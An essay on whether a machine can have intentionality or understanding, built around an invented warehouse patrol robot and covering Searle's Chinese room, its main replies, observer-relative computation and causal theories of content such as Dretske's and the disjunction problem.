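# Whether a security robot could have intentionality or understanding

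## The question and the example robot

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine built for a task could have states that are about the world, understand its orders and form intentions, or whether people could only describe it as if it did. A robot that guards a building is a useful example because its work is hard to describe without the words used for a human guard. The robot picks out people, sorts them under labels such as "intruder" and acts on the result.

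The example is an invented robot that patrols a warehouse at night. It has cameras, a map, wheels and a loudspeaker. At 3 a.m. it meets a cleaner who has left her badge at home. The robot enters its alarm state, the internal state in which it stops, announces that the area is closed, blocks the exit and calls a human guard. The cleaner puts down her bucket and waits.

Someone watching might ask whether the alarm state is about the cleaner, as a human guard's suspicion would be, and whether the robot understands the word "intruder" in the message it sends to the guard. They might also ask whether the robot intends to keep the cleaner in, or whether a heavy object has simply come to rest in front of the door.

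With one exception, a yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another. Even if the alarm state is about the cleaner, the word "intruder" could be a mere label. In a simple program, an engineer could replace it with "code 7" throughout, the guard could learn the new code, and the robot would go on as before. Understanding the word and intending to detain someone can also occur separately. A night manager who follows the scene on a screen understands the word but may have no intention of keeping anybody in. A sheepdog blocking a gateway seems, to most people, to intend to keep the flock in, though it has no word for a flock. The exception is that an intention to keep the cleaner in would itself have to be about the cleaner, so anyone who denies that the robot has states about her must also deny that it intends to detain her.

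### Aboutness and its relatives

Intentionality is the property of being about something. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example of a belief about icebergs, which has this property, though icebergs themselves do not. Likewise, the warehouse cleaner's worry that she will miss her bus is about the bus, while her bucket is not about anything. The philosopher Franz Brentano revived the term in 1874 and claimed that all mental phenomena, and no physical ones, are directed at an object in this way. He concluded that the mental could not be a kind of physical thing, but Dennett and Haugeland note that this conclusion is far from generally accepted today.

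The content of a state is what the state is about and how it represents that thing. If the robot's alarm state has a content, it might be that a person without a badge is at the door. Aboutness differs from ordinary relations because a state can be about something that does not exist. The robot cannot block a door that does not exist, but a coat on a hook could set off the alarm state, which would then represent a person who is not there. This is misrepresentation, in which a state represents the world falsely. Aboutness also depends on how the thing is described. If the robot is standing next to the cleaner, and the cleaner is the longest-serving employee on the site, then the robot is standing next to the longest-serving employee. It does not follow that the alarm state represents her as an employee. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a man who believes that Jones is harmless but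 does not believe that the Mad Strangler is harmless, although Jones is the Strangler.

An intention is only one kind of mental state that has intentionality, but the two words are often confused because they look alike. To have an intention is to be set on doing something, as the cleaner is set on finishing the aisle and going home. Her belief that the robot is faulty also has intentionality, but it is not an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* distinguishes intentions by their distinctive role in bringing about actions.

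The sign above the warehouse exit is about the exit, but only because people use it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A state has original intentionality if it is about something independently of anyone's use or interpretation, as the cleaner's thought about the exit seems to be. John Haugeland, in a passage reproduced in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's course notes *Robot Intentionality II*, argues that at least some intentionality must be original, since it cannot all be derived. The robot's alarm state has derived intentionality, because the robot's makers can write in the manual that it means an unauthorised person. The dispute is over whether it could also have original intentionality.

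Dennett and Haugeland call the idea that an artefact cannot have intentionality of its own a persuasive theme, but not really an argument. They explain its appeal with an encyclopedia, which is about things only because people made it for their own use. If it is put into a computer that answers typed questions, it is still a tool. If the computer is given a goal, such as winning at chess, the goal still seems to belong to its makers. In the passage in the Corpus Christi notes, Haugeland suggests that the trouble with sentences may be less that they are artefacts than that they are inert, since they never do anything with what they mean. The patrol robot differs from a sentence at least in that it acts.

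Two more terms recur throughout the debate. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. To decide whether the alarm state is a suspicion, a functionalist would ask what causes it, how it combines with the robot's other states and what it leads to. It would not matter that the robot contains silicon where the guard has neurons. The Corpus Christi notes make a closely related point, that a thing's powers depend more on its structure than on its material, with the example that cubes made of the same material as billiard balls would be poor for playing billiards. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience. The cleaner has it, since there is something it is like to be her when a loudspeaker goes off in the dark. Whether the robot has it too is a further question, and philosophers disagree about whether the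 other questions depend on it.

### Three versions of the robot

How the robot turns camera input into wheel movement affects several of the arguments, so the example has three versions of the robot. All three have the same body and behave the same way when they meet the cleaner.

In the rule version, programmers have written the robot's behaviour by hand. The program takes in camera pictures, the time and the robot's position on its map. Image software reduces each picture to a few yes-or-no values, including whether it shows a person and whether that person is wearing a badge. The program then works through a list of rules, one of which switches the robot to the alarm state if it is after closing time and there is a person without a badge. In that state, the robot plays a recorded announcement, drives a short distance to the exit and calls the guard. Afterwards, a programmer can point to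 the line of code that produced the alarm.

The trained version takes in the same pictures, time and position, but it has no such list. A neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, scores each action the robot could take next, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. The network got its settings over many simulated nights. The designers gave the robot points, called reward, whenever a person without a badge was still in the building when the guard arrived, and took points away whenever it delayed someone with a badge. After each round, a learning procedure shifted the settings towards whatever had earned more points. The alarm state is a pattern of activity in the network that regularly goes with stopping, announcing, blocking and calling, and no line of the program mentions an intruder.

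The language version runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned from text, and often from images, and produces text. This robot also has a microphone. The model receives the camera pictures, the map position, written standing instructions and anything people say to the robot, such as a supervisor's order at the start of the shift to let no intruder out. It computes which piece of text is likely to come next, adds that piece and repeats. A control program treats some of the phrases as commands to the wheels and the telephone link and sends others to the loudspeaker. At 3 a.m. the model produces a line reporting an intruder near the exit, followed by the commands that raise the alarm. If the cleaner explains about her badge, this version can reply to her. Replacing "intruder" with "code 7" would also make a difference here, because how the model handles a word depends on the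 text it learned from.

### What deployed security robots do

Robots roughly like this are in use, though people still make most of the decisions that the patrol robot makes alone. In Atlanta, the company Undaunted rents out robotic dogs that guard apartment complexes. It started in January 2025 and had 60 dogs on patrol when FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool'* reported on one complex. By late October 2026 it had 134, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026). At the complex FOX 5 visited, a human team checks the camera alerts at night and sends out the dog if something looks suspicious.

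Reports differ on who steers real security robots. iDNES.cz's *Už i pracovníky ostrahy nahrazují roboti. V Atlantě hlídkují robotičtí psi*, a Czech article that relays Reuters, reports that remote operators direct the robots' movements while software flags suspicious activity. Infostart's *Robotkutya-zsaru éles bevetésen* (2026), from Hungary, describes robots that patrol by themselves, with guards able to take over. Practice may vary between sites. There is less doubt about who speaks. WSB-TV's *Robotic ‘dog’ patrols metro Atlanta, helping stop crime before it happens* (2026) describes a dog that warned two suspected burglars, "This area is restricted", which is nearly what the robot in our example announces. But Undaunted's founder told the station that a person speaks through every robot. If a person spoke that warning, its meaning came from the speaker, and the robot raised no more of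 a puzzle than a telephone does. The invented robot is a better example because it makes its announcement and blocks the door before any human is involved.

Other security robots divide the work with humans in much the same way. The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL’s bus terminal* describes a trial in Kuala Lumpur, begun in June 2026, in which a robot detects unattended bags or smokers and alerts a controller, who assesses the situation, dispatches guards and can speak through the robot. DroneDog, a four-legged robot that patrols building sites, follows programmed routes while human analysts watch and can intervene, according to Equipment World's *DroneDog Security Robot Patrols Your Jobsites So You Don’t Have To*. Knightscope (2026), an American patrol-robot maker with 434 clients, says it combines its machines and software with licensed human agents, some of them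 armed.

Newer products come closer to the invented robot. CNA's *Amazon's Ring launches flying camera, autonomous security robot* reports that Ring announced its Rover on 10 November 2026 for $999.99, with deliveries from 16 December. The Rover patrols offices and warehouses on a schedule or drives to the source of an alarm, and it has a siren, but Eastern Eye's *Amazon turns its Astro robot into a business security guard* says it streams footage to users, who can also send it to a particular spot. Rhombus (2026), which sells security cameras, says that its patrol robot Recon uses language models to complete complex assignments, which makes Recon the closest of these machines to the language version. Recon sends live video to operators, but it can also set off automated deterrents. Most of these descriptions come from the companies that sell the machines, and "autonomous" in them refers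 mainly to driving and detecting.

### The robot in the fountain

People describe security robots in mental terms, though it is unsettled whether those terms fit. On 17 July 2017, a Knightscope K5, a 300-pound patrol robot, fell into a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office and shopping complex in Washington, D.C. Knightscope had spent a little over a week on site programming the robot and mapping the property, the building's manager said in a report from Boise State Public Radio (2017). Some people on Twitter called the fall a suicide. In *Security robot ends up in Washington, D.C., fountain* (2017), CBS News wondered whether the robot had even wanted to call for help. Knightscope tweeted in the robot's voice that humans can take a dip in the heat but robots cannot.

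Unlike those jokes, other reports used milder mental words in sentences that were harder to tell from plain reporting. The trade magazine Security Sales & Integration wrote in *Robot Security Guard Drowns in Office Water Fountain* (2017) that the robot "decided to roll down the stairs". Engadget's *Drowned security robot wasn't a victim of foul play* (2017) inferred that because the robot had left its prescribed route, it "had to have made a decision" to do so.

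Knightscope's investigation found that the software that checks for wheel slip had missed a skid on loose brick, which made the robot's system for recognising drops unsuitable at that spot, a company spokesperson told Robitzski (*'Suicidal Robot' Investigation Finds There was 'No Foul Play'*). The company had retrieved the data from the robot's black box, according to Keating (2017), in *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself*. Knightscope was investigating its own product, but its explanation matches what people had first suspected.

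That explanation doesn't involve a decision, let alone a wish to die. But it does describe the software as "unable to detect" a skid, which implies that there was something for the software to get right. That is close to saying that its states are about the ground. Dennett and Haugeland point to a similar habit in psychology, where theories meant to avoid such vocabulary end up using it, for instance by defining a stimulus as the "perceived" stimulus. The explanation about the bricks rules out suicide, but it doesn't show whether "detect" was any more literal than "decided".

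### Where meaning might come from

Philosophers have given very different accounts of what would make such words literally true of a machine. Some hold that running the right program is enough for understanding, a claim that John Searle attacks with his Chinese room thought experiment. Others appeal to the robot's sensors, whose causal links with people and doors might ground its symbols, that is, connect them to the things they stand for. A third group appeals to purpose, so that the alarm state would be about intruders because its job is to signal them. Daniel Dennett appeals to interpretation. To take what he calls the intentional stance is to predict a thing by treating it as a rational agent, and on his view a thing that this predicts well enough has beliefs and goals. Accounts based on language tie understanding an order to using its words correctly among other speakers. For intention,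 one candidate is commitment, which means being settled on a plan and letting it govern what one does next. Some philosophers think that none of this amounts to meaning without consciousness, or without a living body that has something to lose.

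## Whether running a program can give a robot understanding

On one view, the patrol robot needs only the right program to understand the word "intruder". Any machine that ran the program would understand the word, whatever the machine was made of and whoever carried out the steps. If the rule version does not understand the word, supporters of this view would say that its programmers have written too few rules or the wrong ones, and that better rules would fix this. The American philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room, his thought experiment against this view, in 1980, and philosophers still disagree about whether it succeeds.

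### Schank's programs and the locked room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, took as his example the programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

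Searle disputed two claims about such programs, that the machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. He called the general view behind them strong AI, according to which a computer with the right program really has a mind. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. Searle added that he was not saying Schank himself was committed to the two claims, but Schank had come close to the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank wrote in 1978 that his program SAM understood stories, by which he meant that it built a linked causal chain of what took place in the story. By 2015 he held that no computer can understand what people tell it.

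Searle proposed testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory says. The test can be applied to a program because a person can carry one out by hand. Alan Turing, a founder of computing, had already written a chess program in 1948 that a person could follow on paper without knowing how to play chess.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and is not sure he could tell it from Japanese. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then pass in a third batch, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program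 and the symbols he hands back the answers.

After a while Searle follows the rules so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions in English equally well, but he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese by running the program either. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French better than German, but he puts his understanding of Chinese, and the computer's, at zero.

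A later version puts the argument in numbered steps. In the terms that Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, uses, syntax is the shape and arrangement of symbols, and semantics is what they mean. Slightly reworded, the steps are:

1. Computer programs are purely formal: they consist of rules for handling symbols by their syntax.
2. Human minds have contents, which is to say semantics.
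3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and it is not enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not the same thing as having a mind, and it is not enough to produce one.

Searle uses the room to support premise 3. He concludes only that running the right program is not enough by itself to make a machine understand, which is a narrower claim than the argument's reputation suggests. He thinks that machines can think, because human beings are biological machines, and he leaves open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon. He makes the further claim that such a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's. Even if he is right about programs, the patrol robot could still understand "intruder" for some reason other than its program.

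### Whether something other than the man understands

Many critics hold that the whole system, made up of the man, the rule book, the baskets of symbols and the scratch paper, understands Chinese even though the man does not. On this view, called the systems reply, he is like a computer's central processor or a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still would not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that the system would not understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

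That last step does not follow, because something can be true of a part of a person without being true of the person. Jack Copeland's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve one. The case for a second understander gets stronger if the conversation covers more than restaurants. The man can say in English what he had for breakfast, but if someone asks him in Chinese, the answer will come from the program and its database, and may describe a breakfast he never ate. David Cole argues that the Chinese answers are not Searle's, because they reflect none of his memories or opinions. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone else, created by the running program. David Chalmers likewise suggests that there could be two mental systems in the same physical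 space.

Searle can refute the claim that whoever runs the program will come to understand Chinese, since he could run it and still not understand Chinese. But defenders of AI can retreat to the weaker claim that running the program produces an understanding of Chinese in something, and Searle's own ignorance of Chinese does not count against that.

Searle reasonably objects to this retreat that the only ground for believing in a second understander is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is what is in dispute. He adds that the Chinese part of the man knows only that one squiggle follows another, and nothing about hamburgers. The physicist Roger Penrose also finds it implausible that a man's calculations should create a disembodied understanding that does not affect his own consciousness. These points show that the critics have not proved that anything in the room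 understands Chinese. But Searle offered the room as a refutation, so he has to rule out the second understander. He does this by insisting that matching shapes could never amount to knowing what a hamburger is, which is premise 3, the claim the room was supposed to support.

### A man inside the patrol robot

Schank's computer received only text and had no experience of restaurants. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one, or have had it explained in terms of things they have seen and eaten, so it would not be surprising if the computer failed to understand the word. Some of Searle's critics therefore proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera to see with and limbs to act with. They said such a robot would have genuine understanding, unlike Schank's computer. This argument is called the robot reply, and the patrol robot is already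 the kind of machine it describes.

Searle has two answers to the robot reply. The first is that the reply concedes that understanding is more than handling symbols, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. This is a fair point against strong AI, but it doesn't show that a patrol robot lacks understanding, because the robot's cameras and wheels give it those relations whether or not strong AI is true.

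Searle's main answer is to put the man back in, this time in place of the robot's computer. Suppose the rule version is much larger, and the man sits in a cabin inside it. Strips of numerals from the cameras, the clock and the map come in through a slot, but nobody has told him where they come from. He works through a rule book that covers both the image software and the list of rules, and at 3 a.m. he reaches an instruction to push out a slip marked with a certain shape. The slip closes a circuit, the loudspeaker plays the announcement, and the robot drives to the exit and stops in front of it. The man does not know that there is a cleaner, an exit or even a robot. To him, the camera's input is just more symbols to look up. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only as a result of its wiring and its program.

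However, what the man knows is a poor guide to what the robot knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside it following his notebooks. Searle would not be guilty of anything, because he did not do the smashing. Similarly, if the cleaner complained that someone had kept her in the building against her will, it would be odd to blame the man in the cabin. If somebody asked "What do you see?", he could only describe his four walls, while a robot that could talk would mention a person near the exit. These examples show that questions about the robot are separate from questions about the man. They do not show that the robot sees anyone or means to keep the cleaner in, and perhaps nobody in the warehouse intended that.

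The British philosopher Margaret Boden calls Searle's argument a category mistake. The man in the robot plays the part of its brain, and we don't normally credit brains with understanding. When the cleaner sees the robot, no region of her brain sees it or knows what it is for. Even if the robot does have states about people, we should expect some component of it, taken alone, to have none.

Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation, agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the brain's program is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought a machine could have them if it had the right causal connections to the world. A connection that runs through a little man with a rule book may well be the wrong kind, but that does not show that every connection is. In the actual patrol robot, the camera signal reaches the wheels without a person in between. Fodor later went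 further and claimed that a set-up with a man in the middle does not run the program at all, which Searle called perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms he had received. Fodor's 1980 argument does not depend on this later claim.

The man might not stay ignorant. Tim Crane argues that if Searle memorised the rules and then started acting among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what some of the symbols meant. A man in the cabin who felt the robot lurch forward each time he pushed out a particular slip might begin to do the same. Crane accepts that this gives up the idea that thinking is only symbol manipulation, because the understanding comes from contact with the world.

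Searle concedes that if a robot looked and behaved enough like a person, and we knew nothing more about it, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had intentionality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. He thinks we would drop the idea once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. On his view, if the cleaner thinks the patrol robot suspects her, she should stop thinking so once she sees its list of rules. Yet a complete account of the neurons that send her home at the end of her shift would not oblige anyone to stop saying that she is worried about missing her bus. Searle therefore has to explain why an explanation by program should replace the mental one when an explanation by neurons does not. His reason is that the program is merely formal, so the argument again depends on premise 3.

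### Boden and the English rule book

The man in the room understands English, which he needs in order to follow his rules. The abstract of *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (Boden, 1988) rejects both Searle's claim that computational theories cannot help us understand the mind and his claim that computer hardware obviously lacks the causal powers to produce a mind. *Boden's Reply*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, calls the second half of her strategy the English reply. It uses the man's understanding of English to argue that there is intentionality in the room.

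To follow a rule such as "put this sign next to that one", the man has to understand it. If he stands in for a computer's processor, his understanding of the rules should also correspond to something in the computer. Boden thinks it does. An instruction in a program has built-in consequences, because it makes the machine do something, and she holds that this gives the program "a toehold in semantics". This meaning is causal, since it lies in what the instruction brings about and not in any object it names. John Haugeland goes further, claiming that we can make sense of a processor as running a program only if we take it to respond to the instructions as meaningful.

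In the rule version, this would give a sort of meaning to the command that switches the robot into the alarm state. In Boden's sense, the command means what it makes the robot do. This is a small result, because a sergeant's order to halt is about halting in the same way, and someone could obey it without any idea of what an intruder is. A difference between the man and the processor also weakens the parallel. The man does what the rule says because he has understood it, while in the processor one set of voltages causes another and nothing reads the instruction. This is no more a case of understanding than a lock opening when its key is turned.

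The English reply weakens the thought experiment more than it supports the case for understanding in machines. Searle gives an intelligent adult a role that requires no intelligence. Readers naturally look to that person for any understanding in the room, and find none when he reports that the Chinese means nothing to him.

### The luminous room

Premise 3 has now come up several times. Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, attacked it directly. In Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, they agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but deny that he has shown that no program could. They construct an argument of the same form that we know to be bad:

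1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces are not the same thing as luminance, and they are not enough to produce it.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not the same thing as light, and they are not enough to produce it.

Imagine that someone made this argument soon after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support premise 3, the objector describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's theory, this should produce electromagnetic waves and so light up the room, but the room stays pitch-black. The objector says that surely nobody could produce light merely by moving forces around.

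Maxwell was still right. The magnet does send out waves, but at a frequency about a million billion times too low for anyone to see. The dark room only makes vivid how impossible it seems that forces could be light, yet the objector concludes that it is impossible. The Churchlands list other people who reasoned the same way, such as the philosopher George Berkeley, who could not make sense of the idea that sound is just waves in the air. They say premise 3 of Searle's argument already carries 90 per cent of the weight of the conclusion.

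The analogy also suggests why the intuition about the room is so strong. A man working by hand is enormously slower than a computer, just as the magnet is slower than light. Daniel Dennett argues that speed matters to intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is happening in time to act on it is not intelligent in practice. With the man in the cabin, the patrol robot would reach the exit long after the cleaner had left. But the philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that slowness cannot rule out thought, and the Stanford entry adds that meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. Maudlin seems to be right. If so, slowness explains why the room seems to us to lack understanding, but does not show that this intuition is correct.

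The luminous room shows that Searle cannot establish premise 3 from the way the Chinese room strikes him, but it does not show that the premise is false. Maxwell had a theory that predicted how electromagnetic waves behave, and those predictions could be compared with light. Nobody in 1990 had a similar theory for symbols and meaning, and the Churchlands acknowledge that how the brain manages meaning is unknown. They also doubt that rule-based programs will ever produce a mind, but they base this doubt on how such programs have performed rather than on the Chinese room.

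Searle replied that premise 3 is a logical truth. In his example, the man gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Nothing in the symbols makes one reading more correct than the other. Searle also rejected the comparison with light, because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists can investigate, whereas a formal symbol can only bring about the next step of the program.

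### Whether computation depends on an observer

Searle soon took the thought about chess further in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. He separated the question in the title from the question of whether the mind is a program, which he believed he had already settled. His new claim was that running a program is not an intrinsic feature of anything. Physics has voltages but no zeros and ones, and a voltage counts as a one only because somebody treats it that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the molecules in a wall move in some pattern with the same structure as WordStar, an early word-processing program, so an observer could read the wall as running WordStar. If he is right, the claim that the patrol robot runs its program is partly a claim about its engineers, and the theory that minds are programs is worse than false because it lacks a clear sense.

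Chalmers, the philosopher Ned Block and Haugeland reply that a wall does not run WordStar, whatever anyone says about it. A system runs a program only if it goes through the right states because each one causes the next, and would have gone through different states if the input had been different. Under the patrol robot's program, a person without a badge after closing time triggers the alarm state, but a person with a badge does not, and neither does a person without one at noon. The robot does behave this way, so it would have rolled past the cleaner if she had brought her badge.

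An observer could label one arrangement of a wall's molecules "person without badge" and the next "alarm state". The labels fit what happened, but only because the observer chose them afterwards. We have no reason to think the wall would have gone into an arrangement labelled "patrol" if it had started in one labelled "person with badge". For a system to run a program, the program therefore has to match the system's causal structure, including what the system would have done in other circumstances, and an observer cannot create that match by choosing labels.

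This reply also affects premise 1. A program in a drawer is purely formal and does nothing, but a running program is a physical process in which states cause other states. Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle's answer to this kind of objection was that computers do have physical effects, such as giving off heat, but defenders of strong AI cannot appeal to them because, according to strong AI, the machine's physical features make no difference. His answer leaves out the robot's causal organisation, meaning which states lead to which others and under what conditions. A functionalist can appeal to that organisation because it is more than marks on paper, yet could be the same in a machine made of different materials.

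### What carries over to the patrol robot

Chalmers and the others are probably right that the rule version runs its program, but that doesn't settle what the program's states are about. Suppose a parcel depot installs the same list of rules. The value that stood for a person now stands for a parcel, the value for a badge stands for a shipping label, and closing time is the time of the last collection. After that time, a parcel without a label puts the machine into a state in which it plays a recording, blocks a chute and calls the supervisor. The list and the causal structure it describes are the same in both places. If running the list were enough to make the alarm state about people, the depot machine's alarm state would be about people too.

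This supports Searle's narrow conclusion for the rule version, without relying on what a man in a room would feel. Running through its list is not enough to make the robot understand "intruder", since "code 7" would work just as well in the list. The image software is different because it would not work at the depot unchanged. It responds to people, and there would be none on the conveyor belt. But it is tied to people because they set it off when they walk in front of the camera. That connection is a fact about the robot and its surroundings, which is what the robot reply appeals to.

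Searle thought his argument also applied to neural networks. In his 1990 article, he replaces the room with a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one unit in a network. Together they produce correct answers in Chinese, but none of them understands a word of it. A 1961 Russian story by Anatoly Mickevich used a similar idea. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

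Churchland and Churchland answer that no neuron in a human brain understands English either, although the whole brain does. They add that a gym is far too small, because a simulation with one person for each connection in a human brain would need about a hundred trillion people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. If it were built, they say, we should expect it to think. They also claim that the Chinese room argument does not apply to networks, because a network transforms patterns of activity and does not follow rules for manipulating symbols.

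That last claim does not help the trained version much. A digital computer runs its network by multiplying and adding numbers, and a man with a pencil could do the same sums without knowing they were about a warehouse. Searle points out that a machine that takes one step at a time can compute anything a parallel one can. If no program is enough for understanding, neither is a trained network on a computer, because it is still a program. The same holds for the language version. But the same objections apply too. The man's ignorance is no better evidence about the network than it was about the room, and Copeland argues that Searle commits a fallacy when he infers that a network cannot understand because someone simulating it does not.

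A programmer typed the word "intruder" into the rule version, but nobody typed anything like it into the trained version. This difference matters more than the number of units working at once. Searle says that such intentionality as computers appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them, and the rule version makes it easy to see what he means. The trained version's engineers, however, have to discover, by watching the network on many nights, that a certain pattern of activity goes with people who have no badge. They could be wrong, because the pattern might really go with people in dark clothing, who happened to be the ones without badges during training. If they can be wrong, there must be a fact about the pattern that doesn't depend on what they think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a photograph of Turing, which is a picture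 of Turing even if everyone who sees it takes it for someone else. We cannot tell from the Chinese room whether the fact the engineers missed is about meaning or only about what tends to set the pattern off.

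## Whether sensors can give a robot's states meaning

One simple proposal is that a state is about whatever reliably sets it off. On this view, if people in dark clothing reliably activate the trained network's pattern, the pattern is about them, whatever the engineers think. Philosophers call theories that develop this idea causal theories of content. The robot reply to Searle needs a theory of this kind because it appeals to the robot's connections with the world without explaining which of them give a state its meaning.

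The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Dennis Stampe's 1977 work with starting much of the current interest in these theories. It illustrates their appeal with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, but it is a picture of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. Causation apparently explains why the picture is of her, which resemblance cannot do.

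Causal theorists want to explain original intentionality, so they cannot say that the alarm state means an intruder because the programmers meant it to. They can only appeal to physical conditions that would hold whatever anybody thought about the robot. They also have to allow for error. Smoke in a forest means that there is a fire, and twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it cannot be false, because if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. But a belief that there is a fire can be false. A causal theory therefore has to explain how connections like the one between smoke and fire can give rise to states that can be wrong.

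### Dretske's condition and the mannequins

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, made one of the first systematic attempts to explain meaning in terms of information in a 1981 book. As Jonathan Cohen explains in *Information and Content*, Dretske held that a signal carries the information that something is F only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is F is 1. Given the receiver's knowledge alone, the probability must be less than 1, so a signal cannot inform receivers of what they already know. The link between the signal and the fact must also be more than a coincidence. A thermometer carries no information about the temperature of the room next door, even if both rooms are at 20 degrees, because its reading would have been the same if the other room had been colder.

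Suppose the warehouse starts storing shop-window mannequins. They wear no badges, and in poor light the patrol robot's software sometimes classes them as people. To keep the sums simple, anyone without a badge after closing time counts as an intruder, including the cleaner, and nothing except intruders and mannequins sets off the alarm state. One month goes like this:

| | Met by the robot | Share followed by the alarm state | Expected alarms |
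|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |
| Mannequins | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Total | 25 | | 10.75 |

The probability that an alarm comes from an intruder is 4.75 divided by 10.75, or about 44 per cent. The alarm is useful evidence because it raises the probability that the robot has met an intruder rather than a mannequin from 5 in 25, or 20 per cent. But Dretske's condition requires a probability of 1, so the alarm does not carry the information that there is an intruder. Even if a better camera cut the false alarm rate for mannequins from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, the probability would rise only to about 96 per cent.

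Lowering the probability that the condition requires doesn't help. If 40 per cent were enough, the alarm would carry the information that the robot has met an intruder, but also that it has met a mannequin, since the probability of a mannequin is 56 per cent. If the threshold were 50 per cent, the alarm would carry only the information about the mannequin.

What a receiver can learn from a signal depends partly on what she already knows. If the guard knows that a lorry took all the mannequins away this afternoon, she can be certain from the alarm that there is an intruder. But her knowledge can't explain how the robot's state gets its content, because that knowledge is itself a state with content, and the explanation would be circular.

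Another option is to drop certainty and say that the alarm state is about its most frequent cause. In this month, the state would be about mannequins, and every alarm that an intruder set off would be a mistake. If the owner sold five of the mannequins, the expected number of alarms from the remaining 15 would fall to 4.5, and the state would then be about intruders. It is hard to believe that selling mannequins could change what the robot's state is about when nothing in the robot has changed.

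A third option is that the state is about whatever is most likely to set off the alarm, but this makes its meaning too narrow. Intruders set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time and mannequins only 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent is an average. Intruders who walk towards the camera under a lamp probably set it off almost every time, and those who crouch behind a pallet do so less often. By this rule, the state would be about well-lit intruders facing the camera, and an alarm caused by someone crouching would be false.

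### The disjunction problem

The content "intruder or mannequin" does satisfy Dretske's condition, because the probability that the robot has met one or the other, given the alarm, is 1. But if the alarm state means "intruder or mannequin", it is never wrong. A guard who finds a mannequin can call the alarm useless, but not false. If a coat on a hook sets off the alarm next week, we can add coats to the content, so that alarm won't count as a misrepresentation either.

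Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem, because a disjunction in logic is a statement with "or" in it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone sees a fox in the distance and takes it for a dog. A causal theory must explain why the person's mental symbol means "dog", which makes it false this time, rather than "dog or fox", which would make it true.

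One might accept this result for a machine as crude as the rule version. Perhaps its alarm state is about human-shaped things in general, and its makers only wish it were about intruders. But the same reasoning applies to the human guard. If a mannequin in a dark aisle makes her think there is an intruder, her thought is false, and any theory that makes it true is wrong. So a causal theorist who wants to explain her thoughts as well as the robot's states can't accept the longer list.

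The problem also arises when no one makes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that being asked what kind of animal is named Fido can make a person think of dogs. The question causes the thought, but the thought is about dogs, not the question. Similarly, a supervisor could ask the language version what to call someone who breaks in at night, and the question might activate much the same states as a real intruder would, but those states should not count as partly about questions.

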